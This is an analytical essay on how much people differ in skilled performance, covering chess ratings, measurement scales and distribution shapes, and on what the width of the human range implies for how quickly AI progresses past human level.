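# How much people differ in skilled performance, and what this implies for the speed of AI progress

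## What it means to say that people differ by a lot

People differ in how well they do almost any skilled task, from chess and running to selling, programming and medical diagnosis. Psychologists and economists measure these differences for purposes such as hiring. The differences also interest people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that improves from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best has to pass everyone in between. *The range of human intelligence*, a web page from the research group AI Impacts, which studies the likely pace of AI, examines whether the distance from a weak to a top human performer is large or small, and whether AI would cross it slowly or quickly.

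The human range is that distance, measured on a stated scale between two named endpoints. The crossing time is the time between the first AI system at the level of the weak performer and the first one above the best human. A wide range can still be crossed quickly if AI improves fast enough. A gap of 2,000 chess rating points takes forty years to cross at 50 points a year, but four years at 500. Before discussing speed, though, we need to define what counts as a "large" difference in skill.

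### Ranks, differences and ratios

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual terms for types of measurement scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

An ordinal scale gives only the order. Mineral hardness is an example, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal units but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the ratio changes when the temperatures are converted to 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, so forty seconds is twice as long as twenty seconds even when both are converted to minutes or hours.

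On an interval scale, you can replace every score x with ax + b (with a positive), but on a ratio scale you can only replace it with ax. Adding b moves the zero, which changes the ratios between scores. Stevens put intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70 in any useful sense. Statisticians have disputed his scheme for decades, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users never dealt with the original criticisms. The point about ratios doesn't depend on this dispute, because it is arithmetic.

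### What a chess rating means

Chess has an unusually good scale of skill, and it is an interval scale. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, began work on it in 1959. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, explains that the results of games determine the differences between players' ratings and that nothing determines the zero. The usual formula today, which Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use to rate language models, is

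expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is a player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

- For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the stronger player expects 1/1.316 = 0.76 of a point per game.
- For 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1 = 0.909. The stronger player takes ten points for every one that the weaker player takes, so 400 points correspond to ten-to-one odds.
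- For 2,000 points, 10^(−5) is 0.00001, and the expected score is 0.99999. The weaker player can look forward to about one point in 100,000 games.

The last figure is an extrapolation, since nobody plays 100,000 games against a beginner. The 2,000 points are a sum of many smaller gaps, each estimated from games between players close enough in strength that the weaker one sometimes wins or draws, and errors in the small gaps add up. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) examined 1.54 million games rated by FIDE, the international chess federation, and found that players rated exactly 400 points above their opponents scored 88.2 percent. The formula predicts 90.9 percent, and the official table in FIDE (2023), which repeats Elo's original one and rests on a slightly different curve, gives 92 percent. Sonas concluded that real differences in strength were about five-sixths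 of the rated ones. If that held across all 2,000 points, which is far from certain, the odds would be about 15,000 to one instead of 100,000 to one.

AI Impacts uses chess ratings of about 800 for a beginner and 2,800 for a world champion. The ratio between them, 3.5, is meaningless because it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no predictions, because d would stay the same, but the ratio would fall to 3,800/1,800, or 2.1. Subtracting 700 instead would raise it to 21. Elo called the numbers attached to any level of play "entirely arbitrary". In an interview with Badger Chess (1982), he said he had kept the general features of the older scale to avoid confusing people.

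FIDE has since changed the ratings themselves. In March 2024 it gave every player below 2,000 an extra 0.40 × (2,000 − rating) points, using a formula published with its new regulations. A player rated 1,000 moved to 1,400, so a champion rated 2,800 went from 2.8 times that player's rating to twice it without either of them playing a game. The difference between them also fell, from 1,800 points to 1,400. Sonas, who proposed the change, wanted to keep the players' order and alter only the spacing, according to the Chess.com report *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. Ratings below 2,000 had been predicting results badly, as the lecture notes in University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explain. So even the scale's units are not naturally equal, and officials have to keep checking them against results.

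The chess site Lichess describes a valid way to turn ratings into a ratio. Raising 10 to the power of each player's rating divided by 400 gives two numbers, and the players' expected points against each other are in proportion to those numbers. The champion's number is 100,000 times the beginner's. This is a ratio of odds in head-to-head play, and it doesn't measure differences in chess knowledge or in the quality of moves, which chess engines can grade separately.

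### Measures of spread

Three measures are common for quantities that do have a ratio scale, such as sales or published papers. Suppose ten salespeople close 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 34 deals in a month, 100 in all.

The best-to-worst ratio is 34/2, or 17. This ratio is easy to understand but rather sensitive to small changes. If the weakest seller had closed one deal instead of two, it would have doubled to 34, and with no deals it would be undefined. It also tends to grow with the size of the group, since a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme case.

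The second measure is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For these ten people it is 8.6 deals and the mean is 10, so the percentage is 86. Job performance researchers call this percentage SDp when it measures workers' output. It uses everybody's result and is almost the same whether the weakest seller closed one deal or two, but the best seller affects it a lot. Without that person it drops to 47 percent.

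The top tenth's share of output is the simplest of the three measures. The top tenth of people closed 34 percent of the deals. If everyone had closed the same number, the top tenth's share would have been 10 percent.

All three require a true zero, which chess ratings lack. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) describes the records of more than 130,000 German players, rated on a national scale built on the same assumptions as Elo's. The mean rating is 1,592 and the standard deviation is 369. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 23 percent, but subtracting 600 from every rating would raise this to 37 percent for the same players. Differences between ratings can still be used to predict game results. A player one standard deviation above the mean should score about 89 percent against an average player.

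### Three shapes of distribution

Distributions with the same average can have very different numbers of extreme cases, depending on their shape. Three shapes recur in research on human performance.

The normal distribution is the symmetrical bell curve. It arises when many small independent influences add together. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its height at x is

f(x) = e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

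About two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and beyond that they thin out very fast.

A log-normal distribution arises when the influences multiply. If a scientist's output depends on ideas times persistence times skill at writing, someone 50 percent better on each of the three produces 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as much. The logarithm of the quantity then tends towards a bell curve, while the quantity itself has a long tail to the right:

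X = e^(μ + σZ), where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

(μ and σ now describe the logarithm of X.)

In a power law, or Paretian, distribution the share of cases above x falls as a fixed power of x:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above a minimum m

With α = 2, for every hundred people who exceed a given level, one exceeds ten times that level, however high the level is. When α is 2 or less, the tail is so heavy that the theoretical standard deviation is infinite. The standard deviation computed from a sample then never converges as the sample grows, so a measure like SDp is close to useless.

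The table works out one case of each. The parameters are chosen for illustration and do not describe any particular occupation.

| Distribution | Output of the top tenth | Best in 1,000, compared with the median | Best in 1,000,000, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20% of mean | 14% | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 39% | 22 times | 116 times |
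| Power law, α = 2 | 32% | 22 times | 707 times |

The two skewed distributions give nearly the same level of performance for a one-in-a-thousand person, but levels that differ sixfold for a one-in-a-million person. A sample of a few thousand workers will often be too small to tell the distributions apart, even though they imply very different levels of performance for the best person in the world.

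Changing the unit can also change the shape of a distribution. Vaci and Bilalić report that German chess ratings follow a normal distribution. Converting those ratings to the Lichess kind of number, 10^(rating/400), gives a log-normal distribution in which the top tenth of players hold about 80 percent of the total. So "chess skill follows a bell curve" and "a few players have most of the chess strength" can both be true of the same players at the same time.

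### Who is in the comparison

How much people differ depends on which people are included, known as the reference population. If a chess champion is rated 2,800, the human range is 2,000 points when it starts at 800, as it does for AI Impacts. It is about 2,200 points when it starts at 600, the approximate rating of an adult beginner in the University at Buffalo notes, and more than 2,700 when it includes the schoolchildren rated below 100 in the same notes. It is 1,400 points when it starts at 1,400, the bottom of the official list in FIDE's regulations. The extreme choice is to include everyone. AI Impacts points out that some comatose people will fail at almost any cognitive task, so the range for nearly every skill would then start at zero.

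Researchers more often make the opposite choice, usually because they have no other data. Studies of a profession cover people who have already been admitted, trained and kept on. Differences among them are smaller than in the population they came from, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If the German ratings followed an exact bell curve with mean 1,592 and standard deviation 369, about one player in twenty would be above 2,200, which was FIDE's original threshold. The standard deviation among those players would be about 140 points, less than half that of the full group.

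Restricting the range of skill in a sample can also change conclusions that don't seem to depend on spread. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, compared the FIDE and German databases, each with around 120,000 players. Players entered the FIDE records at about age ten with ratings near 1,900 and then improved slowly, while the German players entered as novices and improved quickly. Earlier work on the FIDE records had concluded that stronger players decline more slowly with age. In the German data, which covered the full range, experts declined faster than other players just after their peak and levelled off sooner.

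A sample restricted to surgeons is suitable for measuring how much surgeons differ from one another, but poorly suited to measuring the distance from an untrained adult to the best surgeon alive. Even the German database is a restricted sample, since it contains only people who liked chess enough to join a club.

### Ability, performance, output and reward

The remaining trouble is that "how good someone is" covers several quantities, and they do not have the same spread.

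Ability is what a person can currently do, averaged over good days and bad. It reflects practice as well as talent, and AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the measured difference between people comes from general cognitive ability and how much from learning or non-cognitive skills.

Performance is what a person did on one occasion. Elo thought that performance in a single game could not be measured objectively, and he wanted a rating to be based on at least thirty games. He made a rating class 200 points wide, equal to one standard deviation of an individual's performances, so that the weakest player in a class on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on an off day. Adding this variation to the spread of ability in the German example raises the standard deviation of performances on a single occasion from 369 to about 420 points. Among the players above 2,200 it rises from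 about 140 to about 240, so most of the variation in any one event comes from who happened to be playing well. One-off tests therefore exaggerate differences in ability, most of all in a group already selected for skill.

Career output depends on time and opportunity as well as ability. A researcher who works for forty years may publish eight times as many papers as an equally able one who works for five. Papers, patents and sales have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one person produced eight times as many as another, but that ratio does not apply to their ability.

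Reward means pay, prizes and fame, and it often depends more on rank than on the margin between people. A tournament may pay its winner twice as much as a runner-up who finished half a point behind. Prize money is also on a ratio scale, so the factor of two is real. But half a point in one tournament is well within the ordinary variation of either player's results and may reflect no difference in ability.

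## The view that the human range is narrow

Chess ratings, sales figures and IQ scores all compare people with other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this makes the differences look far bigger than they are. His short essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) explains this view using diagrams from his lectures. One shows a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Albert Einstein at the other. He says intelligence looks this way in everyday life because humans deal socially only with other humans. Another shows a line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, with the idiot right next to Einstein, and continues to the right beyond them.

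Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He thinks Einstein had at most some "minor genetic differences", like tweaks to an engine. He places the chimpanzee much further away in brain design, and adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the idiot from Einstein.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky reserves that side for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He first met the idea of a Jupiter Brain at the age of twelve, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. The distance above humans affects only how much further AI can go. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide that range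 is compared with the distance below it, which AI has to cover first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the gap between a dumb and a clever person may look large to humans, "yet in a less parochial view the two have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth). His book also cites Yudkowsky's warning, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that AI might seem to make a sharp jump in intelligence purely because people mistake the village idiot and Einstein for the ends of the scale. A machine improving at a steady pace could pass the mouse and the chimpanzee without impressing people much, then overtake everyone they knew in quick succession.

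### From the diagram to a short crossing time

The diagram has no time axis, so a prediction about speed needs more than the position of the dots. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A single scale of intelligence covers animals, people and possible machines.
2. People sit close together on it, because their brains are nearly the same, and the chimpanzee sits much further down.
3. AI moves up this scale at a roughly steady pace and does not slow down when it reaches people.
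4. Therefore the crossing time is short compared with the time AI took to reach the weakest people.

Suppose AI needs 60 years to reach the village idiot. If the human range is a fortieth as long as the stretch below it, AI crosses it in 18 months. If it is a tenth as long, AI takes six years. So "short" in the conclusion is relative, and we can't convert it to years without knowing how narrow the range is. Yudkowsky doesn't define the village idiot either, but the argument works only if this is someone with an ordinary healthy brain.

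The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that, on this view, forecasters should distrust timelines in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, and so on in even steps.

*Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) gives the third premise some support. It calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker". Neurons fire slowly, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. Computers don't have these limits, so there is no obvious reason for AI to stall where human evolution stopped. This is a decent argument against a natural barrier at the human level, but it gives no reason to expect a steady pace on the way there.

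Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the chimpanzee comparison in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, stresses how alike human and chimpanzee brains are. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Another page, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, describes a smooth path from one brain to the other, with no obvious line between a society of monkeys and one that will walk on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that gradual improvement in AI could also produce sudden changes in what it can do.

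Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems grow much faster than primate brains did. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released about four years later, is 1.8 trillion. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little over nine months. But this growth amounts to about five fourfold increases, and it would be odd to say that AI made five leaps like the one from chimps to humans between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Parameter count is evidently a poor stand-in for brain size. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the thresholds are. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of research.

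The 2008 and 2025 versions are hard to reconcile. In the first, people have similar abilities because their brains are alike, and chimpanzees are far less capable because their brains are different. In the second, chimpanzees' brains are also very similar to ours, yet chimpanzees are nowhere near building a rocket. If a modest physical difference can produce a gap that large between species, then similar brains are weak evidence that two people have similar abilities. Healthy adults' brains do differ in size by much less than a factor of three, but that answers the objection only if ability rises smoothly with brain size, which it doesn't at a threshold.

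The authors think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their argument that superintelligent AI would be fatal requires only that AI eventually surpasses people, at whatever speed, so it does not depend on a narrow human range.

### Why people look so different from one another

Anyone who places Einstein close to the village idiot on a scale of intelligence has to explain why their results are so far apart. One reason is that the usual scales are designed to tell people apart. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, with 100 as the average and 15 points as one standard deviation. If everyone's ability moved halfway to the average, the test's publishers would recalibrate it and everyone would get the same score as before.

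Chess ratings depend only on results, and a small advantage can decide every contest. Suppose one sprinter always runs 100 metres in 10.0 seconds and another always takes 10.2. The first wins every race, so a rating based on results would put an enormous gap between them. Yet their times differ by only 2 percent, and a cheetah would beat both by several seconds. On the narrow view, the 2,000 rating points between a beginner and a world champion likewise predict who wins but are little help in judging how far either player's ability is from a mouse's. Whether chess players differ as little as these sprinters is an empirical question. The ratios that the psychologist David Wechsler collected for simple human capacities are closer to direct measurements, like the sprinters' times.

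Another argument for the narrow view is that much of the visible gap between, say, a physicist and a restaurant manager comes from training two fairly similar people for different work. Yudkowsky asks people to imagine a virus that kills enough high-IQ people to shift the whole distribution down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he says, but they might be people who would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. Adults would treat them as bright from an early age, they would come to see themselves that way, and universities would train them for the empty jobs. The thought experiment makes it plausible that somebody would fill the physics posts, but it doesn't show how good their physics would be, and the wide view of the human range depends on that.

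Holders of the narrow view also attribute great discoveries partly to circumstance and luck. In his next essay, *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky credits Julian Barbour's book *The End of Time* with curing him of the idea that Einstein had something magical about him. Barbour recounts the long controversies behind Einstein's problem, which Einstein knew about when he tackled it. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein would have been just one more genius if he had picked a less important problem, given up after a year or lost out to a faster rival. A reader of the essay objected that Einstein may have been the reason none of those things happened. Choosing the right problem and seeing the value of persisting could be part of being more intelligent. The luck explanation therefore removes some of the gap only if those choices were luck, and the essay gives little reason to think so.

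Science also rewards whoever makes a discovery first. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a 2024 forum post, takes Einstein's record as evidence that small differences in intelligence near his level have huge effects. One commenter replied that Einstein discovered so much new physics because he was somewhat more insightful than anyone else at the time, which "says almost nothing about absolute capabilities of intelligence". If he had had a slightly better rival, Einstein would have made far fewer discoveries with the same intelligence.

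Yudkowsky accepts that Einstein was impressive for a human but thinks he was nowhere near the limit. He says that doing physics with a brain that evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat is like building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. *My Childhood Role Model* notes that a human brain needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. It also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, somebody awake for 16 hours a day has time for 192 a day, or 5,760 a month, a rate nobody comes close to.

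### The missing unit

All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Kolmogorov complexity, brain volume and exam marks would each give a different scale, and Yudkowsky's diagram has no unit. The most developed recent version of this objection is in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To reduce that ability to a single number, somebody has to divide the possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, score the system on all of them and combine the scores. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as reasonable would give a very different result.

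They expect the trouble to be worst for AI, which may be superhuman at one task and hopeless at a neighbouring one. Even for animals, it is unclear whether vision or grasping with five fingers should count as intelligence. Excluding such abilities ignores much of what brains do, but including them favours animals that are good at them.

Any sensible scale that includes other animals probably puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein in the same order. The usual reply that the unit doesn't matter rests on this, but the order doesn't show how far apart they are. Yudkowsky's essay also describes a rival scale, which Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, had noticed some academics seeming to use. It spaces the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and Einstein evenly. People who use this scale agree with Yudkowsky about the order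 but disagree about the distances.

The order of the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein does not determine the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the chimpanzee scores 1, the village idiot 10 and Einstein 12, the two men are 2 points apart and the idiot is 9 points above the chimpanzee, as the narrow view requires. Replacing every score x with 10^x keeps the same order, but now the idiot is about 10 billion points above the chimpanzee and Einstein is 990 billion points above the idiot.

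So the reply needs a stronger form. Alexander gives one in his summary, that the gap between humans is trivial on any objective measure, whether that is the amount of evolution needed to produce it, the number of neurons, brain structure, or performance on various tasks. This is convincing for the biological measures. Evolution took millions of years to turn an ape into a human, while the same human population produces both village idiots and Einsteins in every generation.

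Performance is much harder to reconcile with this view. Nearly every adult is far better at language than any chimpanzee, so people score close together on that task. But in theoretical physics, the chimpanzee and the village idiot both score zero. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that a scale such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity would put Einstein far from everybody else. He considers that scale a biased choice, and asks whether any scale that is natural from a non-human perspective would put Einstein so far from the village idiot. He wants to measure whatever in the brain produces accomplishments, rather than the accomplishments themselves.

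Measuring the human range in neurons or evolutionary time is reasonable, but it makes the third premise harder to defend. AI developers don't reproduce abilities in the order they evolved. Computers overtook people at arithmetic early on, while vision, which even mice have, was very hard to program. A short distance on either measure means a short crossing time only if AI progress is steady on that measure, and nobody has shown that it is.

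### Whether language models have vindicated the picture

Some defenders of the narrow view think that events since 2024 support it. They say that until the end of that year, the best language models could barely reason. By the summer of 2025, two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. If AI can improve that much in eight months, they argue, it can't take very long to cover the rest of the human range.

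Yudkowsky's own verdict is more mixed. He wrote in 2025 that AI had arguably only reached the village-idiot level with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that the stretch in dispute was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. That is about five years, which is still much longer than anyone expecting weeks would have predicted. But he also said that he had underestimated the distance, and confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein.

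Treating the recent gains as vindication of the narrow-range view also assumes that a result in one field shows where a system ranks on a general scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an excellent score on one type of task can't justify that assumption, since a strange intelligence may do badly on another. If they are right, both when AI passed the village idiot and how long it takes to cross the human range depend on the task.

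A fast crossing of the human range is evidence that the range is narrow only if AI improved at a steady pace, and whether the pace was steady depends on the unit of measurement. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete and has found roughly exponential growth. Such growth is roughly steady when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in hours. Going from 100-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks is one doubling, as is going from one hour to two, but it adds a hundred times as many hours.

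Language models don't test one version of the narrow view. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core which nobody has discovered yet, that the human brain proves such a core is possible, and that AI built on it would need very little computation to train. If that is correct, a slow crossing of the human range by language models wouldn't be evidence against this version, and their Olympiad medals wouldn't be evidence for it.

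## The view that the human range is wide

People with nearly identical brains can still perform very differently. AI Impacts accepts that human brains are extremely similar, but argues that on tasks people care about, the range of human performance is large compared with the range below it. It takes no position on how far intelligence could extend above humans.

AI Impacts distinguishes performance from development effort, which is how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. It has no formal unit for either. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on development effort, but most of the evidence about people concerns performance.

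### From zero to the best

On most tasks, some people score zero or close to it. AI Impacts has the impression that there are people at every level from complete incapacity to world champion, so the lowest scorers aren't isolated outliers. Even at recognising a cat, some people do only slightly better than they would in a coma. AI Impacts offers no data for this, and says it is more interested in where normal performance falls between the worst and the best.

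The main claim of this view is that the best people are many times better than mediocre ones. Examples include roughly tenfold differences among scientists in one laboratory and, though this is more doubtful, among programmers. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these comparisons cover only people already in the field, so they are subject to range restriction.

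AI Impacts infers from such multiples that most of the scale lies above the mediocre level. If a mediocre researcher produces 1 unit of work and the best produces 10, the mediocre one is 1 unit from the bottom and 9 from the top. This inference holds only if a score of zero means zero ability. A student who scores zero on the Putnam can do plenty of mathematics, but the problems are too hard to show it. On an easier exam, that student might score 60 percent and the winner 100, and most of the scale would then lie below the mediocre level.

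Physical differences give this view some further support. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. People's heights can differ by a factor of four and commonly differ by a factor of 1.5. The most accurate paintings are hard to tell from photographs, while some people's paintings are arguably hard to tell from a monkey's. AI Impacts says these cases "weakly suggest" a wide range in cognition too, but some of them support the view more than others. On a scale from zero to the fastest runner's speed, a mediocre runner is about a quarter of the way up over a mile but about halfway up over 100 metres. On a scale from zero to the taller person's height, someone two-thirds as tall is two-thirds of the way up.

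The history of AI also suggests that the human range is wide. AI took decades to get from weak to top human play in chess, Go and checkers, which is hard to reconcile with a range so narrow that AI should cross it almost at once. AI Impacts warns that board games may be unusual, and that general intelligence may behave differently because training makes less difference to it. In a later case study, AI Impacts found that AI took only three years to get from untrained to trained human level at image classification. Past progress would also be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

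### The median practitioner

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that in many skills, including mathematics, theoretical physics, fiction, programming, music, invention and the video game StarCraft, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and that this may be the norm. The author cares about the width of the range because it affects how long people will have between AI that matters economically and AI that threatens human existence.

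The post's example from chess is that the gap between Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a dumb one. Rough ratings for the three are 2,850, 1,000 and 0. In rating points, the upper gap is 1,850 and the lower one 1,000, a ratio of less than two. The author gets a far bigger ratio by converting the gaps into odds:

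- Carlsen against the median player: 10^(1,850/400), or about 42,000 to one.
- The median player against the weakest: 10^(1,000/400), or about 316 to one.

The first number is about 133 times the second. One critic objected that odds multiply along a chain of players, while distances along a line add up. A player as far above the median as the median is above the weakest would have a rating of 2,000, and another step of the same size would lead to 3,000, which is past Carlsen. Measured in rating points, then, the gap from the median to Carlsen is less than twice the gap from the weakest to the median, rather than the 133 times the author claimed. The critic seems right, because the dispute is about where to place people on a line. The median player is still nearer to the weakest than to Carlsen.

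The post also relies on the slow progress of game-playing programs, but acknowledges that AI may have crossed the human range quickly in generative art. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* calls even a crossing time of years to decades "a tiny amount of time, historically speaking".

Training is another complication. One reader of the post pointed out that a thousand years ago the median human couldn't write or do arithmetic at all, and suggested comparing how fast humans and monkeys learn. The reader cited a 1960s paper on the oddity problem, in which subjects pick the odd one out of several objects. Learning it took 1,470 trials for monkeys, 1,310 for chimpanzees, 760 for children aged four to six, and 138 for the best humans.

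The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans and 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the two gaps are about equal. The children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed only 1.9 times as many as the children. Both comparisons give some support to the view that the human range is wide. But the weakest humans were small children, and adults may differ much less. This is also a single old study, which the reader found after about ten minutes of searching.

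Another reader suspected that people would appear to differ widely in specifically human activities, such as writing fiction, and less in things other animals also do, such as finding a path through a maze.

### Tasks that only the best can do

The post's most dramatic examples are tasks at which the median human seems no better than an infant, a chimpanzee or a rock. The median human couldn't have invented general relativity before 1920 and can't solve the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

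A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* replied that this is circular, because these tasks are by definition at or above the extreme top of human ability. Almost everyone would fail them however narrow the human range was. Suppose every adult could high-jump somewhere between 2.00 and 2.10 metres. With the bar at 2.09, nearly everybody fails, and a list of passes and failures makes the few who clear it look incomparably better than the rest, even though nobody can jump more than 10 centimetres higher than anybody else. Similarly, most professional mathematicians can't solve a Millennium Prize problem, but they are still far better at mathematics than a chimpanzee.

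The author conceded that this was "a valid objection" and proposed considering a whole activity, such as research in pure mathematics or algorithms, instead of particular feats. The author still felt that dumb humans can't do such research at all, and that median humans can contribute but are potentially much closer to the dumb ones than to the best.

This version avoids the circularity, because research includes easy problems as well as hard ones. But it is still an intuition, and testing it would require a way to add up contributions of very different value.

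The critic found the new version reasonable but thought mathematical research might require a minimum level of ability that lies within the human range. People just above that level could contribute while people just below it could not, so a small difference in ability could look like a difference in kind. The critic considered it plausible that a mind somewhat above the best humans would have insights completely beyond them, which would make the human range in mathematics fairly narrow, but also plausible that it would not, and that people already cover much of what is possible.

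### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two views

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing when he first heard it, and then found the slow progress in games convincing too. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tries four explanations of how both could be right.

The first explanation, which Alexander takes from AI Impacts, is that harmful mutations make some brains work worse than others, even though all brains follow the same design. Alexander accepts that this explains why people vary, but he doesn't think it explains why the variation looks so large compared with the distance between a mouse and an average person.

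Perhaps, instead, brains are so specialised for other things that they play chess very inefficiently, like a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft and who has to build a calculator out of blocks in the game. Bad players would then be using very little of their brain's power, and good players much more. This explanation seems to fit driving less well, because driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, yet Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

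Alexander also considers the possibility that AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall performance falls in the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. He is still surprised that the average would fall within that range so often.

One of his readers answered this well by arguing that people compare humans with computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets or in political glad-handing. The same selection could affect the evidence from games. AI Impacts says it left out arithmetic, for example, because it hadn't investigated it well enough.

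Alexander's last explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and humans differ immensely. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept gaining 4 points a year, it would reach the village idiot's score 12.5 years after it started and Einstein's 37.5 years after that.

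He considers a real measure that might behave like this, the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Whether the gap between mice and chimpanzees is bigger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans depends on whether the gaps are measured as ratios or differences. The ratios are 5 and 3, and the differences are 2 and 5.

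Absolute brain size supports Alexander's view a little better. It ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, and he says this spread of 450 is about the same as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. His own figure for chimpanzees is 275 to 500, which makes the gap at least 550, though he would also narrow it somewhat to allow for their lighter bodies. He calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence and thinks it probably understates human variation, because most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

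The example of whales convinces him that such a lopsided scale is possible. The difference in size between two kinds of blue whale is larger than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. Humans may likewise have so much brainpower that they differ from each other by more than two much less intelligent species do.

If AI kept improving at a steady rate, it would take a long time to cross a range this wide. But such a wide range would also mean that evolution made humans vastly more intelligent in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admits that AI progress up to 2017 didn't fit this pattern, and that he favours this explanation mainly because he can't think of another.

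### Broken machines and better designs

Even if people agreed on how wide the human range is, they might learn little from it about the speed of AI progress. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, explains why using the example of a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look almost the same, but some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might expect it to match the fastest of these soon after it matched the slowest.

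That would be a mistake if the slow cars just have broken fuel tanks. They already contain almost all the design work for a fast car, so an afternoon's repair might be enough, while the home-made car could need two centuries of development. Similarly, the smartest people may be better copies of the common human design rather than improvements on it. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human years ago without quickly surpassing living people.

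AI Impacts points out that you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but that this doesn't show the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would make it better.

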